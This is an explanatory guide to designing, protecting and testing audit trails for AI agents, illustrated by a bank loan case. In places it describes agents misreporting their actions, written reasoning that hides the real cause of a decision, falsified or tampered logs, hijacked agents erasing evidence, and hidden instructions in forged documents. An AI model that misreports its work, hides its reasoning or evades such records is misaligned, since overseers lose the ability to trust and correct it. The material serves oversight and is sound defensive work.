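To measure coverage of the whole run, Nian and colleagues divide it into phases, each a series of consecutive steps of the same kind. Case 4417 has six: reading, assessment, first review, correction, second review and completion. The missing rejection hides the first review. It also hides the correction, because without the rejection the second scoring looks like a repeat of the first, so one missing entry hides two of the six phases. A report of the share of visible phases should also give the step count, since a missing phase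 might contain one step or a thousand.

An auditor also has to distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody logged. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest marking the start and end of each phase.

### How one missing field makes a rule impossible to check

Suppose the bank has five rules that software could check:

1. No letter leaves without an officer's approval of its text.
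2. The agent scores each application under the rules in force that day.
3. The letter goes to the address on the application.
4. Each bureau query names the applicant.
5. The agent updates the customer record within a day of the letter.

The log is enough to decide the last three rules. It isn't enough for the second because it doesn't record the version of the scoring rules. It also isn't enough for the first. It contains an approval and a letter for case 4417, but the case had two drafts and nothing links the approval to either one, so the agent might have changed the letter after the officer approved it. The share of decidable rules is therefore 3/5, or 0.60.

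Nian and colleagues state as a proposition that an auditor can decide whether the bank complied with a rule only if each field the rule requires is recorded in at least one of the entries that could serve as evidence for it. If even one required field is missing from all of those entries, the answer is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated".

For the first rule, *F* includes the officer's decision, the times of approval and sending, and identifiers for the approved text and the sent text. The log never includes the identifier of the approved text, so the rule is undecidable for this and every other letter the bank sends. Adding a hash of the text to each approval would supply the missing identifier and take only a few dozen bytes, whereas logging ten times as many events without it wouldn't help.

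Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition follows almost directly from the definition, but engineers can easily overlook it because a log with millions of entries looks thorough. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study that ran existing records of agents' work through software that checks rules of this kind. The records rarely included approvals and never included times. The software caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, because the records did not show that somebody had approved them.

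The fields are necessary but not always enough. To check that the agent never queried the bureau about anyone else, an auditor has to know that no query is missing from the log. The framework also leaves out rules that need judgement, such as "Letters must not reveal private facts about other people", which software cannot decide mechanically from any set of fields.

### Tracing responsibility

Responsibility usually runs through a chain, for example from the mailing tool to the agent to the officer who approved the letter and the department that runs the workflow. An action counts as attributable only if the record contains the whole chain. If a sub-agent read the five documents in case 4417 and the log names only the sub-agent, not the agent that assigned the work, those five actions aren't attributable. Neither is the letter, because the log doesn't connect it to an approval, nor the rejection,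 which isn't logged at all. That leaves 5 of 12 actions attributable, or 0.42.

Investigators can't count on filling such gaps later. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's wording, so that an auditor can tell which agent wrote which part of a text after the logs are gone. It attributed 82–87% of the text correctly in groups of four to six agents. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, this fell to 22–24%, close to what guessing might achieve, though competing methods did worse. The method also can't recover a missing approval or check whether a rule was followed.

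The five dimensions are useful mainly as a list of ways a log can fail. Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if every measure passes a threshold, but they give no guidance on setting thresholds. Nobody has yet used the framework for a complete audit of a working system. A bank would learn more from finding out which of its rules it can't check than from comparing its scores with another bank's.

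### A sample entry for a tool call

Here is the entry the bank should have for the letter in case 4417.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry | 4417-11, belonging to case 4417 |
| Time | Requested 14 October 2026, 10:46:35 (UTC+2); finished 10:46:36 |
| Action | Send letter |
| Called by | Loan agent, working for the consumer loans department |
| Input | Letter, draft 2, hash 9f3c…; applicant's postal address |
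| Relied on | Entry 4417-09 (second score) and entry 4417-10 (approval) |
| Permission | Approval 4417-10, valid for one use; this is use 1 |
| Checks | Hash matches the approved text: yes. Application still open: yes |
| Attempts | First attempt |
| Result | Mailing service accepted the letter, receipt 88213 |
| Versions | Model 4.1, agent's instructions 23, loan policy 7, mailing tool 3.2 |

The software around the agent has to write this entry, because the agent might misreport what it did. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a design that writes one entry before each action, a second after it, and another if the action fails. If the bank's computer crashes between the first and second entries, investigators can at least see that the agent was about to send a letter.

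The permission field records how many times an approval has been used, because one approval can otherwise release several letters. Shah and Kathrotia point out that an agent may obtain a new token under the old approval when it retries or restarts after a crash. The count must be stored outside the run's own history, because a restart may erase that history.

The audit trail needs to record the versions because the bank will change all four within six months. Without that record, an investigator who wants to know why the agent misread the bonus might test a newer model that reads it correctly. A product name doesn't identify the version if the supplier updates the model behind it.

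### A sample entry for a human decision

Many logs record only the reviewer's name and the word "approved". An investigator also needs to know what information the reviewer had at the time.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry | 4417-10, belonging to case 4417 |
| Decided by | Officer 218, signed in with her own account |
| Role | Loan officer, may approve loans up to €20,000 |
| Why the run stopped | The agent had corrected the case after a rejection (entry 4417-08) |
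| Displayed | Draft 2, hash 9f3c…; income of €3,200 beside the pay slip line and three months of deposits; notice that she can't recall the letter |
| Opened | Pay slip: yes. Full bank statement: no |
| Time spent | Displayed 10:42:07, decided 10:46:31 (4 minutes 24 seconds) |
| Place in her shift | 31st review |
| Options | Approve, correct, send back with a reason, pass to a senior officer |
| Choice | Approve |
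| Reason | "Income now matches the deposits" |
| Versions | Model 4.1, agent's instructions 23, loan policy 7, review screen 12 |

The matching hash in the two entries lets an auditor check the first of the bank's five rules. The options show whether the officer could have corrected a wrong figure herself.

Banks are most likely to leave out the displayed material field. If the bank redesigns the screen in December, nobody in April will remember whether the October version included the deposits. The bank can store each version of the layout once and record which data filled it for each decision, so it doesn't need a screenshot every time.

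Time spent is weaker evidence, because four minutes on screen may include a phone call and an experienced officer can read a simple letter quickly. It is more useful across many cases, where two hundred approvals in a row at six seconds each suggest that nobody was reading. Recording when in the shift each review took place would let the bank see how its officers' attention changes over a day. The same fields also let a manager monitor individual employees minute by minute, so the bank should decide in advance who may see them and for what purpose.

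### Retries, refusals and handoffs

A log of only successful actions makes any run look orderly. Investigators learn more from failures, such as a blocked letter that the agent later reworded and sent.

The bank also needs a record of refusals, because it can't work out its officers' catch rate from approved letters alone. For the same reason, the log should include automated blocks and requests that expired without an answer.

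Handoffs between agents are the third common gap. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) points out that a useful record has to identify each agent and show its handoffs, the decisions of automated checks, and calls to models and tools. According to *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), OpenAI's toolkit for building agents already records handoffs and the decisions of automated checks by default.

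Separate logs make handoffs harder to follow. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, so tracing one request means joining the logs of all the agents it reached. Passing a shared identifier along with the work would make the logs easier to join. In the loan workflow, this identifier could be the case number, plus a run number for cases the agent processes more than once.

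### Which intermediate outputs to keep

A run produces far more text than anyone will read. The bank can store the full outputs, only their hashes, or the full outputs from a sample of runs.

| Treatment | Outputs in the loan workflow | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Keep whole | Extracted figures, the bureau's report, both scores, every draft an officer saw, the letter as sent | Later steps or people relied on them, and the bank can't reliably produce them again |
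| Keep a hash and a pointer | Pay slips and bank statements, the agent's instructions, the scoring rules | The bank already stores the originals elsewhere |
| Sample | The agent's full conversation with the model, repeated file readings, discarded wordings | Bulky, and rarely needed for a single case |

The bureau's report belongs in the first row because a new query would return today's data and leave another mark on the applicant's file. The drafts belong there because the final letter doesn't show where an error began. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which judges of faulty software changes agreed least about where a fault began when the record contained only the final file.

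A hash can prove that a document is the same one the agent read, but nobody can reconstruct the document from it. If the bank's archive deletes pay slips after three months, a reviewer in month six may have nothing to check the hash against. Hashes also hide short values badly, because anyone could compute the hash of every plausible monthly income and look for a match. A keyed hash, which requires a secret key to compute, prevents this.

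If the bank keeps only a sample of conversations, it has to choose the sample before it knows which cases will matter. It could instead store every conversation for 60 days, then keep only those from cases with a rejection, a correction, a failed check or a complaint, plus a random 2% of the rest. Only the random sample can reveal errors nobody noticed.

Storing outputs alone does not show which ones support a given statement. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that links an agent's claims to the actions, files and checks behind them, and demonstrates it on data analysis and programming. In the loan workflow, such a link would connect "your monthly income is €3,200" in the letter to a specific line of a pay slip.

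### A draft standard for logging

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), draft international standard 24970, covers logging in all AI systems. The draft bases the choice of events to detect and log on risk rather than a fixed list, and the technical documentation must justify that choice. The documentation must also explain how accurate the timestamps are, how privacy limits logging, and what happens when the log's memory is full. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page, already lists a 2026 version, so these details may have changed.

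Three kinds of events trigger logging. The first comes from ordinary operation and includes software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. The second comes from automated monitoring, for example when software detects bias or a gradual change in the model's performance. The third comes from human oversight, such as an officer's correction.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists what entries must record. Error entries must include the code, the severity, the failed operation, any retries and fallbacks, and how the problem was escalated and resolved. Entries also need times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

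This would cover the retries that many logs omit. It fits case 4417 less well, because misreading a bonus causes no software error. The first unusual event is the officer's correction. If she had missed the mistake, the log might contain only a routine request and outcome, unless the bank had decided in its own risk assessment to record extracted income.

### Tracing conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats many companies use to monitor software. Its basic unit is a span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a status. *A^2E* (2026) explains that an agent's whole run is one span, the model and tool calls within it are smaller spans, and links between them show which operation led to which.

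For AI systems, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines standard field names so that tools from different companies can read the same record. For a tool call, the only field it always requires is the type of operation. It recommends the tool's name and requires an error type if the call failed. The call's arguments and result, the text sent to the model and the model's answer are all optional, and a developer has to turn them on.

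With the default settings, the bank would therefore learn that the agent called the mailing tool at 10:46 and that the call took one second, but not what the letter contained or who received it. In Nian and colleagues' terms, coverage would be high but fidelity low.

OpenTelemetry's reasons for this default are good, since prompts and outputs are often large and contain personal data. For live systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the span. An auditor can then follow the reference to the content, and an engineer investigating a slow response never sees the applicant's salary. The bank should also check whether its monitoring tools keep only a sample of traces, which is common for measuring speed but makes an audit trail incomplete.

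The conventions are still changing. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) reports that they now cover agents and whole workflows but still have the status "Development". A bank that adopts them should store the format version with each record, or its software may misread old entries.

### Recording what crosses between components

Shah and Kathrotia of Google argue that many failures happen between tool calls, when the software around the agent moves information between places. They distinguish four such places: the text the model currently sees, the history of the run, long-term memory, and the outside world. Eight kinds of transfer connect them, and an audit trail can record each one.

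Some transfers bring in content that nobody has checked, such as when the agent reads a document, loads instructions and old notes into its working text, or saves something to memory. A forged pay slip with hidden instructions could enter this way, so the record should show where each piece of text came from and how far the bank trusts it.

Other transfers rewrite content and lose part of it. When a run gets long, the software condenses earlier text into a summary, and it may later merge several memories into one. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries kept on average 17% of users' constraints. If an officer tells the agent to ignore bonuses and a summary drops that instruction, the later tool calls still look normal. A record of the constraints before and after the summary would show the loss.

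The remaining transfers are actions, handoffs to other agents, and rollbacks. A rollback can restore the customer record but leave the wrong income in the agent's memory, so the audit trail should list everything the rollback restored.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 simulated runs, half of them with a planted fault. They measured how many faults software could detect from each type of record, and how often it could identify the step where the fault began.

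| Type of record | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Correct step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| All transfers, simple checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| All transfers, with AI checks added | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary failures, because the researchers planted six kinds of fault that their own records were designed to reveal, and a misread bonus was not among them. Removing fields from the full version was more informative. It then identified the right step less often, in only 48.3% of the faulty runs without the links showing which content came from where, 65.0% without the details of approvals and restored states, and 83.3% without the comparisons before and after a rewrite. A bank that can't add everything at once should probably start with the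 links between content.

An organization can combine the three approaches. The draft standard helps it decide and justify which events to log, OpenTelemetry supplies a common format, and the transfer records add fields that the format lacks. Shah and Kathrotia note that software can send these records as spans through existing monitoring tools.

### What the agent's written reasoning can prove

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not give the real reason for a decision, even though an investigator will naturally look for it there. Suppose the agent wrote, "Income is too low for €12,000, so I will offer €8,000." The log proves that the agent produced this sentence, but something other than income may have determined the offer.

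Researchers test this by placing a hint to the answer in a question and checking whether the model mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined models' internals and found that concepts that influence an answer do not always appear in the written reasoning. At the bank, the agent could give income as its reason even though the applicant's postcode had made the difference.

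*Project Ariadne* (2026) altered the reasoning itself. In one case it forced an agent to start from the premise that humans do not cause climate change, and the agent still reached almost the same answer. The paper concludes that the agent used its reasoning to justify the answer after the fact. That conclusion may be too strong, since an agent that notices a false premise and recovers from it is behaving sensibly. The result does show that the stated premise did not lead to the answer.

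The written reasoning still has some value. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, but cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the task. A model probably needs written steps to add up five pay slips, but probably not to choose between two polite ways to refuse a loan.

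According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), reasoning is trustworthy only if each step matters to the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the steps, and the text discloses every critical cause. An investigator can't confirm this by reading. She would have to change something and see whether the result changes, for example by rerunning case 4417 with a different postcode and the same income. Models can give different answers to the same question, so she would need to run both the original and the altered case many times. Even then, she would learn how the system tends to behave, not exactly why it made one decision in October. She can run this test only if the bank kept the inputs and can still use the same version of the model.

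The agent's reasoning may still be worth storing. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that investigators generally can't faithfully reconstruct it from the agent's saved states. The reasoning may also contain a useful lead, such as a remark that the pay slip was hard to read. The bank should label it as the agent's account and keep it apart from the facts that other software recorded.

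An audit trail should also include a separate field where the agent states its conclusion. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated conclusions with their actions. The measured rate of mismatch differed about tenfold depending on whether a simple program guessed the conclusion from free text or read it from an explicit label. An auditor who searches the reasoning for phrases such as "I will refuse" may misread the conclusion and report a contradiction that doesn't exist.

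### Completeness, privacy and cost

Nobody can recreate a missing field later, which is a reason to record as much as possible. But a complete log would gather every applicant's salary, debts and spending in one place, along with details about people who never applied, such as a partner on a joint account. A thief who copied it would get more than from any single system the agent uses. Nian and colleagues accept that full records can conflict with the legal principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary, but have not worked out how to reconcile the two.

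Much of the conflict is about the content of records, not their structure. Times, versions, hashes and links reveal relatively little about an applicant, and most of the bank's rules depend on them. They also take little space and time to record. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, a record averaged 524 bytes and usually took well under a tenth of a millisecond to write. If each application involved 50 transfers, 100 applications a day would produce about 2.6 megabytes of records daily, or less than a gigabyte a year. Screenshots would take much more space, since archiving a thousand of them can require hundreds of megabytes or more.

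The bank can therefore record the structure of every run and be selective about the content. For each item of personal data it records, it should be able to name the rule or the likely complaint that requires it. It can justify recording the extracted income because applicants will dispute it. It has no such reason to record the list of shops on a bank statement, so a pointer to the original is enough.

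Some of these choices will be wrong because, as ISO/IEC observes, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is in use. The bank should add a field when an investigation fails for lack of it, and ask whether it still has a reason to collect any field that nobody has used for two years.

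## Protecting, storing and reading the audit trail

When the applicant in case 4417 complains that the bank cut his loan for no reason, the bank has a motive to alter its own record in its favor. For example, an employee could lower the logged credit score to make the smaller loan look better justified.

The bank also has to prevent the agent from changing the log. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an attacker who hijacks an agent could otherwise use it to erase the evidence. Shah and Kathrotia therefore keep the audit log in a separate store that the agent can't modify.

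### Append-only storage

The simplest way to protect the audit trail is to keep it in storage that allows new entries but blocks changes and deletions. The software around the agent can add entries and auditors can read them, but the people who run the loan workflow can do neither.

This stops the agent and most employees, but not an administrator who can switch the protection off or change a line while copying the log into a new store. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the log stays within the operator's systems. The bank can reduce this problem by having its internal audit department keep the log under separate administrator accounts, so that anyone in consumer loans who wanted to falsify it would need an accomplice in audit.

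For *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) read the documentation of eleven common products for tracing agents and found none with a cryptographic way to detect changes to stored traces.

### Hash chains

A hash chain doesn't prevent changes, but it makes them detectable. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number *i*, h(i) is its hash, and H is the hash function. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, such as 0.

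Real hashes are too long to compute by hand, so in this example H multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the entry, and takes the remainder after division by 997. For the second entry below, 31 × 209 + 640 = 7,119, which leaves a remainder of 140.

| Entry | Content | Hash when written | Correct hash if the score is changed to 540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monthly income €3,200 | 209 | 209 |
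| 2 | Credit score 640 | 140 | 40 |
| 3 | Loan offered €8,000 | 376 | 267 |

If an employee changes the score to 540, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets 40 for the second entry, but the log still contains 140. If the employee also replaces 140 with 40, the mismatch moves to the third entry. To hide the change, he has to recompute every later hash. (With this toy function he could also add exactly 997 to the score and keep the same hash. Real hash functions make it practically impossible to find such a match.)

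### What a chain alone misses

The owner of a log can recompute the whole chain. If the employee replaces 376 with 267 as well, everything matches again. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports that recording each entry with a chain took about 48 microseconds, so rewriting a million entries would take about a minute. The change would be detectable only if somebody had kept the old final hash, 376, where the employee couldn't reach it.

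Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If the employee deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-designed genetic sequences, recommends storing the latest hash and the number of entries separately from the log.

A hash chain also can't reveal that an entry was never recorded. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, made the software around a coding agent falsify its record during 28 runs. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification all 28 times, because the software had computed it from the false record.

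### Signatures and outside anchoring

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that others can check. If the software signs each entry, an employee who can write to the log but doesn't have the key can't forge a new chain. The key holder still can, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that no later check would detect a false record signed with the key. So the bank should not give the key to the people who administer the log.

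Anchoring protects against the key holder too. The bank regularly sends its latest hash to somebody outside its control, and can't later rewrite earlier entries without contradicting that hash. The outside party receives only a few dozen bytes and learns nothing about the applicants. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare the options like this:

| Protection for the latest hash | Whom outsiders have to trust | Cost per entry |
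|---|---|---|
| None | The operator | None |
| The operator's signature | Whoever holds the signing key | Negligible |
| A transparency log, which others can inspect | The log's operator | Low |
| A timestamping service | The service | Low |
| A public blockchain, a ledger copied across many independent computers | Nobody in particular, as long as the blockchain keeps running | Medium |

A blockchain is mainly useful when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on a neutral third party. A bank and its auditors can agree on a timestamping service instead. *Mandato* (2026), which describes a system that timestamps batches of agent records, notes that qualified timestamps also have legal weight in the EU, where the law presumes that the timestamped data has not changed.

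Anchoring protects only entries written before the latest anchor, so anchoring more often gives a forger less time to alter an entry. If the bank writes 5,000 entries in an eight-hour day and anchors every 100, the forger has about ten minutes. At the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues projected, those 50 anchors would cost about $344 a day on the main Ethereum blockchain, or about 11 cents on a network built on top of it.

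### Proving one entry among a million

Suppose the applicant's lawyer wants proof that the log contained the approval in case 4417 when the bank anchored it. With a simple chain, she might need a long series of other entries to check this, but a Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter.

The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It then pairs the results and repeats the process until a single hash, the root, remains. For entries A, B, C and D,

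root = H(H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*))

where *a* is the hash of A, and so on. To prove that C is in the log, the bank gives the lawyer C itself, the hash *d*, and the combined hash of *a* and *b*. She can compute the root from these and compare it with the anchored one.

Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, so a million entries need 20 rounds (2^20 is 1,048,576). The proof needs one hash per round, and 20 hashes of 32 bytes each take up 640 bytes. Doubling the log adds one more hash. The lawyer also doesn't have to see any other applicant's data. *Right to History* (2026) reports that an earlier system needed 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events, and that websites' security certificates already rely on trees of this kind.

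Agent Flight Recorder combines a hash chain, Merkle trees over batches of 100 entries, and anchoring on a blockchain. Writing an entry took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and each entry used 512 bytes instead of 272. The slowest 1% of entries took about 30 milliseconds or more because finishing a batch includes preparing its anchor, which a real system could do in the background.

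Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions.

| Tampering | Detected with a chain | With Merkle trees added | With anchoring added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log for different readers | 0% | 0% | 100% |

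The chain missed changes only to the last entry, because no later entry exists to expose them. The perfect scores apply to attacks on entries the system had already recorded. After an attacker takes over the computer that writes the log, nobody can trust its new entries, but the anchored ones remain protected.

### Checking the log against a second record

None of these protections can show that a log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is chained and signed and passes verification. It lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

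Zhao proves that this is a general limit. Two months can have identical logs even if the agent sent only the logged emails in one month and also sent an unapproved, unlogged email in the other. A check that uses only the log must give the same result for both months, so it can never safely confirm that every email had approval. Signatures don't help, because both logs are correctly signed. A single violation disproves the firm's claim, but confirming the claim takes an independent record that would show any violation.

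Dai and colleagues tested such a record. A separate program logged everything passed between the agent's software and the model, along with every process the software started and every file it changed. The researchers checked each of the two records against the other. On 84 runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this check found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. The runs lasted at most seven minutes, so longer workflows might be harder to check.

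The comparison also found gaps that nobody had introduced on purpose. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left tool calls out of its saved records in 19 of 28 runs. When the model requested several calls at once, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found no independent record of this kind in any of the 16 agent frameworks they examined.

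Every night, the bank can compare the log with a second record, made up of the mailing service's receipts and the credit bureau's invoices. A receipt without a log entry means a letter is missing from the log. If an entry has no receipt, the letter may not have gone out. For the steps inside the bank, the model's supplier may keep a copy of each call. Dai and colleagues retrieved 708 of these copies from one supplier, and all matched the separate program's record exactly.

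### Storage and performance under load

Records can also be lost when several programs write to the log at once. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system to check an agent's actions before they run and log every decision. The log was complete when the system handled one action at a time. It lost 9.7% of the records when two programs wrote to it at once and 31.3% when eight did, in both cases without warning the operator.

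Jing fixed this by making each program lock the file and confirm that its entry had reached the disk before the next program could write. This eliminated the loss, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The reading software also silently skipped damaged lines, so the bank should count damaged lines separately. The bank should also test its own log with as many applications running at once as on its busiest day.

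Searches can become slow too. With 50,000 lines in the log, which the bank would reach in ten days, Jing's system took 164 milliseconds to find a recent entry and 676 to find the oldest. Reading the file backwards cut these times to under 1 millisecond and 228 milliseconds. A system that searches its log before every action needs an index, or it will slow down as the log grows.

Storage is a smaller problem. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a run with 1,000 recorded transfers produces about half a megabyte, at 512 bytes per event. A million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte daily, or nearly 190 terabytes a year. These figures exclude the documents and any second record. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the second record needed slightly more space than the records it checked, and nearly three times as much in the form they stored it.

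### Access, encryption and deletion

The bank should encrypt the personal data in the log and limit who can decrypt it. Agent Flight Recorder uses a separate key for each entry, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the rest. But the system derives those keys from a batch key, so anyone who obtains the batch key can read the whole batch.

The usual way to allow deletion from a record that nobody may change is to keep personal data outside the hash chain and put only its hash inside. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation service for agents that does this. When the retention period ends, the service erases the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry recording the deletion. The chain still passes verification because its hashes never depended on the encrypted content. An auditor can still prove that an officer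 approved a letter on a particular day, but can no longer read the letter.

Backups may still contain the encrypted content, so the bank should also destroy the key. This works only if nobody can recreate it. In Agent Flight Recorder, anyone with the batch key could derive a deleted entry key again, so the bank would have to destroy or replace the batch key as well. Giving each applicant an independent random key would be simpler.

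The hash that remains may still count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) cover similar problems. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, the guidelines generally treat a plain hash as too weak for a public blockchain, and even a keyed hash as personal data. They also warn that encrypted data stays unreadable only until someone breaks the encryption. The bank should therefore anchor only the root of its Merkle tree, never an individual applicant's hash.

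Copies are harder to delete than originals. In *Forget the Lineage* (2026), an AI model wrote summaries and notes from conversations that contained 35 planted secrets. After the researchers destroyed the keys to the original messages, an attacker with all the files could still read 14 of the secrets exactly and find the topics of 22. When the system tracked which notes came from which messages and erased those too, the attacker could recover no exact secrets and only three topics. If the bank deletes a pay slip, the income may survive in the agent's notes, an early draft and the final letter, so the bank needs links between the pay slip and these documents to find every copy.

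The record of a deletion shouldn't repeat the deleted data. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that in 2022 Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation for logging too much information about people's deletion requests.

### Records held by several organisations

The bank, the credit bureau and the mailing service each hold part of a loan's record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a shared system for identifying agents and the organisations responsible for them, a shared log that reveals tampering, and a signature from each organisation on its own part. The signature prevents an organisation from later denying that it vouched for an entry, but doesn't prove that the recorded action happened.

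For each bureau query, the bank could store the bureau's reference number and a hash of the signed report. If the bureau later claims that it sent different figures, the bank can produce the report and show that its signature is valid. The organisations also have to agree how to share the underlying data, because an anchored hash is useless to an investigator who cannot get the document behind it. They should also compare their clocks, or a letter may appear to have left before it was approved.

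Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their own systems.

### Searching and summarising long logs

Reviewers can search a log much more precisely if each kind of information has its own field. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a simulated attack in a log and looked for the safety check that had evaluated it. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct, while a search of the relevant field returned only the correct entry. The researchers chose the questions themselves and compared their system with very basic logs, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. At the bank, a reviewer could use the same method to list every letter whose hash doesn't match an approved draft.

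Reviewers increasingly use AI models for questions that can't be answered from a single field in the record. Dai and colleagues gave three models the records of coding runs and asked what had gone wrong. The models named the right fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the finished code. They were much worse at noticing that somebody had altered a record.

| Reader | Altered records noticed | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
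|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

The models also overestimated the share of their quotations that were supported by more than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Between 4% and 15% of the quotations weren't in the material. Newer models may do better, but the bank can use ordinary software, rather than a model, to check that every quotation appears in the log.

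A summary can mislead without containing anything false. For case 4417, a model might write that the agent assessed the application, an officer approved the letter and the bank sent it. This is true but leaves out the first officer's rejection and the misread bonus, which are what the applicant's complaint is about. Summaries can also easily lose qualifications. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which AI systems merged an agent's stored notes. In 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system, the merged notes kept a claim but dropped the limits on how the agent could use it. Those notes were for the agent's own use, and summaries for human investigators may keep more of the qualifications.

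The bank can reduce these losses by having ordinary software list every rejection, correction, block, retry and approval before a model summarises the rest. Each sentence of the summary should cite the number of the log entry it is based on, so a reviewer can check the ones that matter. The model should also have no tools except one for reading the log, because hidden instructions in a forged pay slip could mislead it as they misled the loan agent.

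## Testing whether review, intervention and records work

A bank can have a review point, a stop button and a full log, and still send out wrong letters. Suppose its officers reject 3% of the agent's drafts. If 30 drafts in 1,000 are wrong and the officers catch them all, they reject 30. If 200 are wrong and the officers catch 15% of them, they also reject 30, and 170 wrong letters go out. In general,

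rejection rate = *b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

where *b* is the share of drafts that are bad, *r* is the share of bad drafts that officers catch, and *f* is the share of good drafts they reject by mistake. The log gives only the rejection rate. Another year of logs would make that figure more precise but would not separate the three unknowns.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to pick out signs of trouble from everything else. The person can miss a problem or raise a false alarm, so a test should report *r* and *f* separately.

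A single accuracy score can make the less safe design look better. In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, people made the right decision 80.8% of the time with the screen organised by consequence and 77.5% with the log in time order. Half of the requests were unsafe. If only one in 100 had been, the same error rates would have given 85.7% for the screen organised by consequence and 87.3% for the log. The log would have scored higher even though its readers approved more unsafe requests.

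### Planting errors among real cases

To measure *r*, the bank needs letters that it already knows are bad. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends putting invented failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses into the stream of approvals. The bank could run such a seeded test as follows.

1. Build the cases from closed applications with the personal details changed. The misread bonus in case 4417 is a good model because an officer has already caught that error once.
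2. Ask a second expert to confirm that each case contains a real error, and that an officer could find it from the screen and the documents behind it.
3. Block the effects. The mailing system must refuse these case numbers whatever the officer decides, and the credit bureau query must return a stored report. Staff should try out the block with a blank letter before they use any seeds.
4. Mix the seeds into the ordinary queue, at different times of day and for every officer.
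5. Record each decision, tell the officer soon afterwards that the case was a test, and keep the seeds out of the bank's lending figures.

Officers should know that the bank runs such tests, but not which cases are seeds.

Good seeded errors are hard to write. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in scientific papers to test AI reviewers, but the first set was too easy to be useful. To make the errors harder to find, they also had to delete information, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. The bank could likewise leave a debt off the list, an error that an officer would miss if she checked only the figures in front of her.

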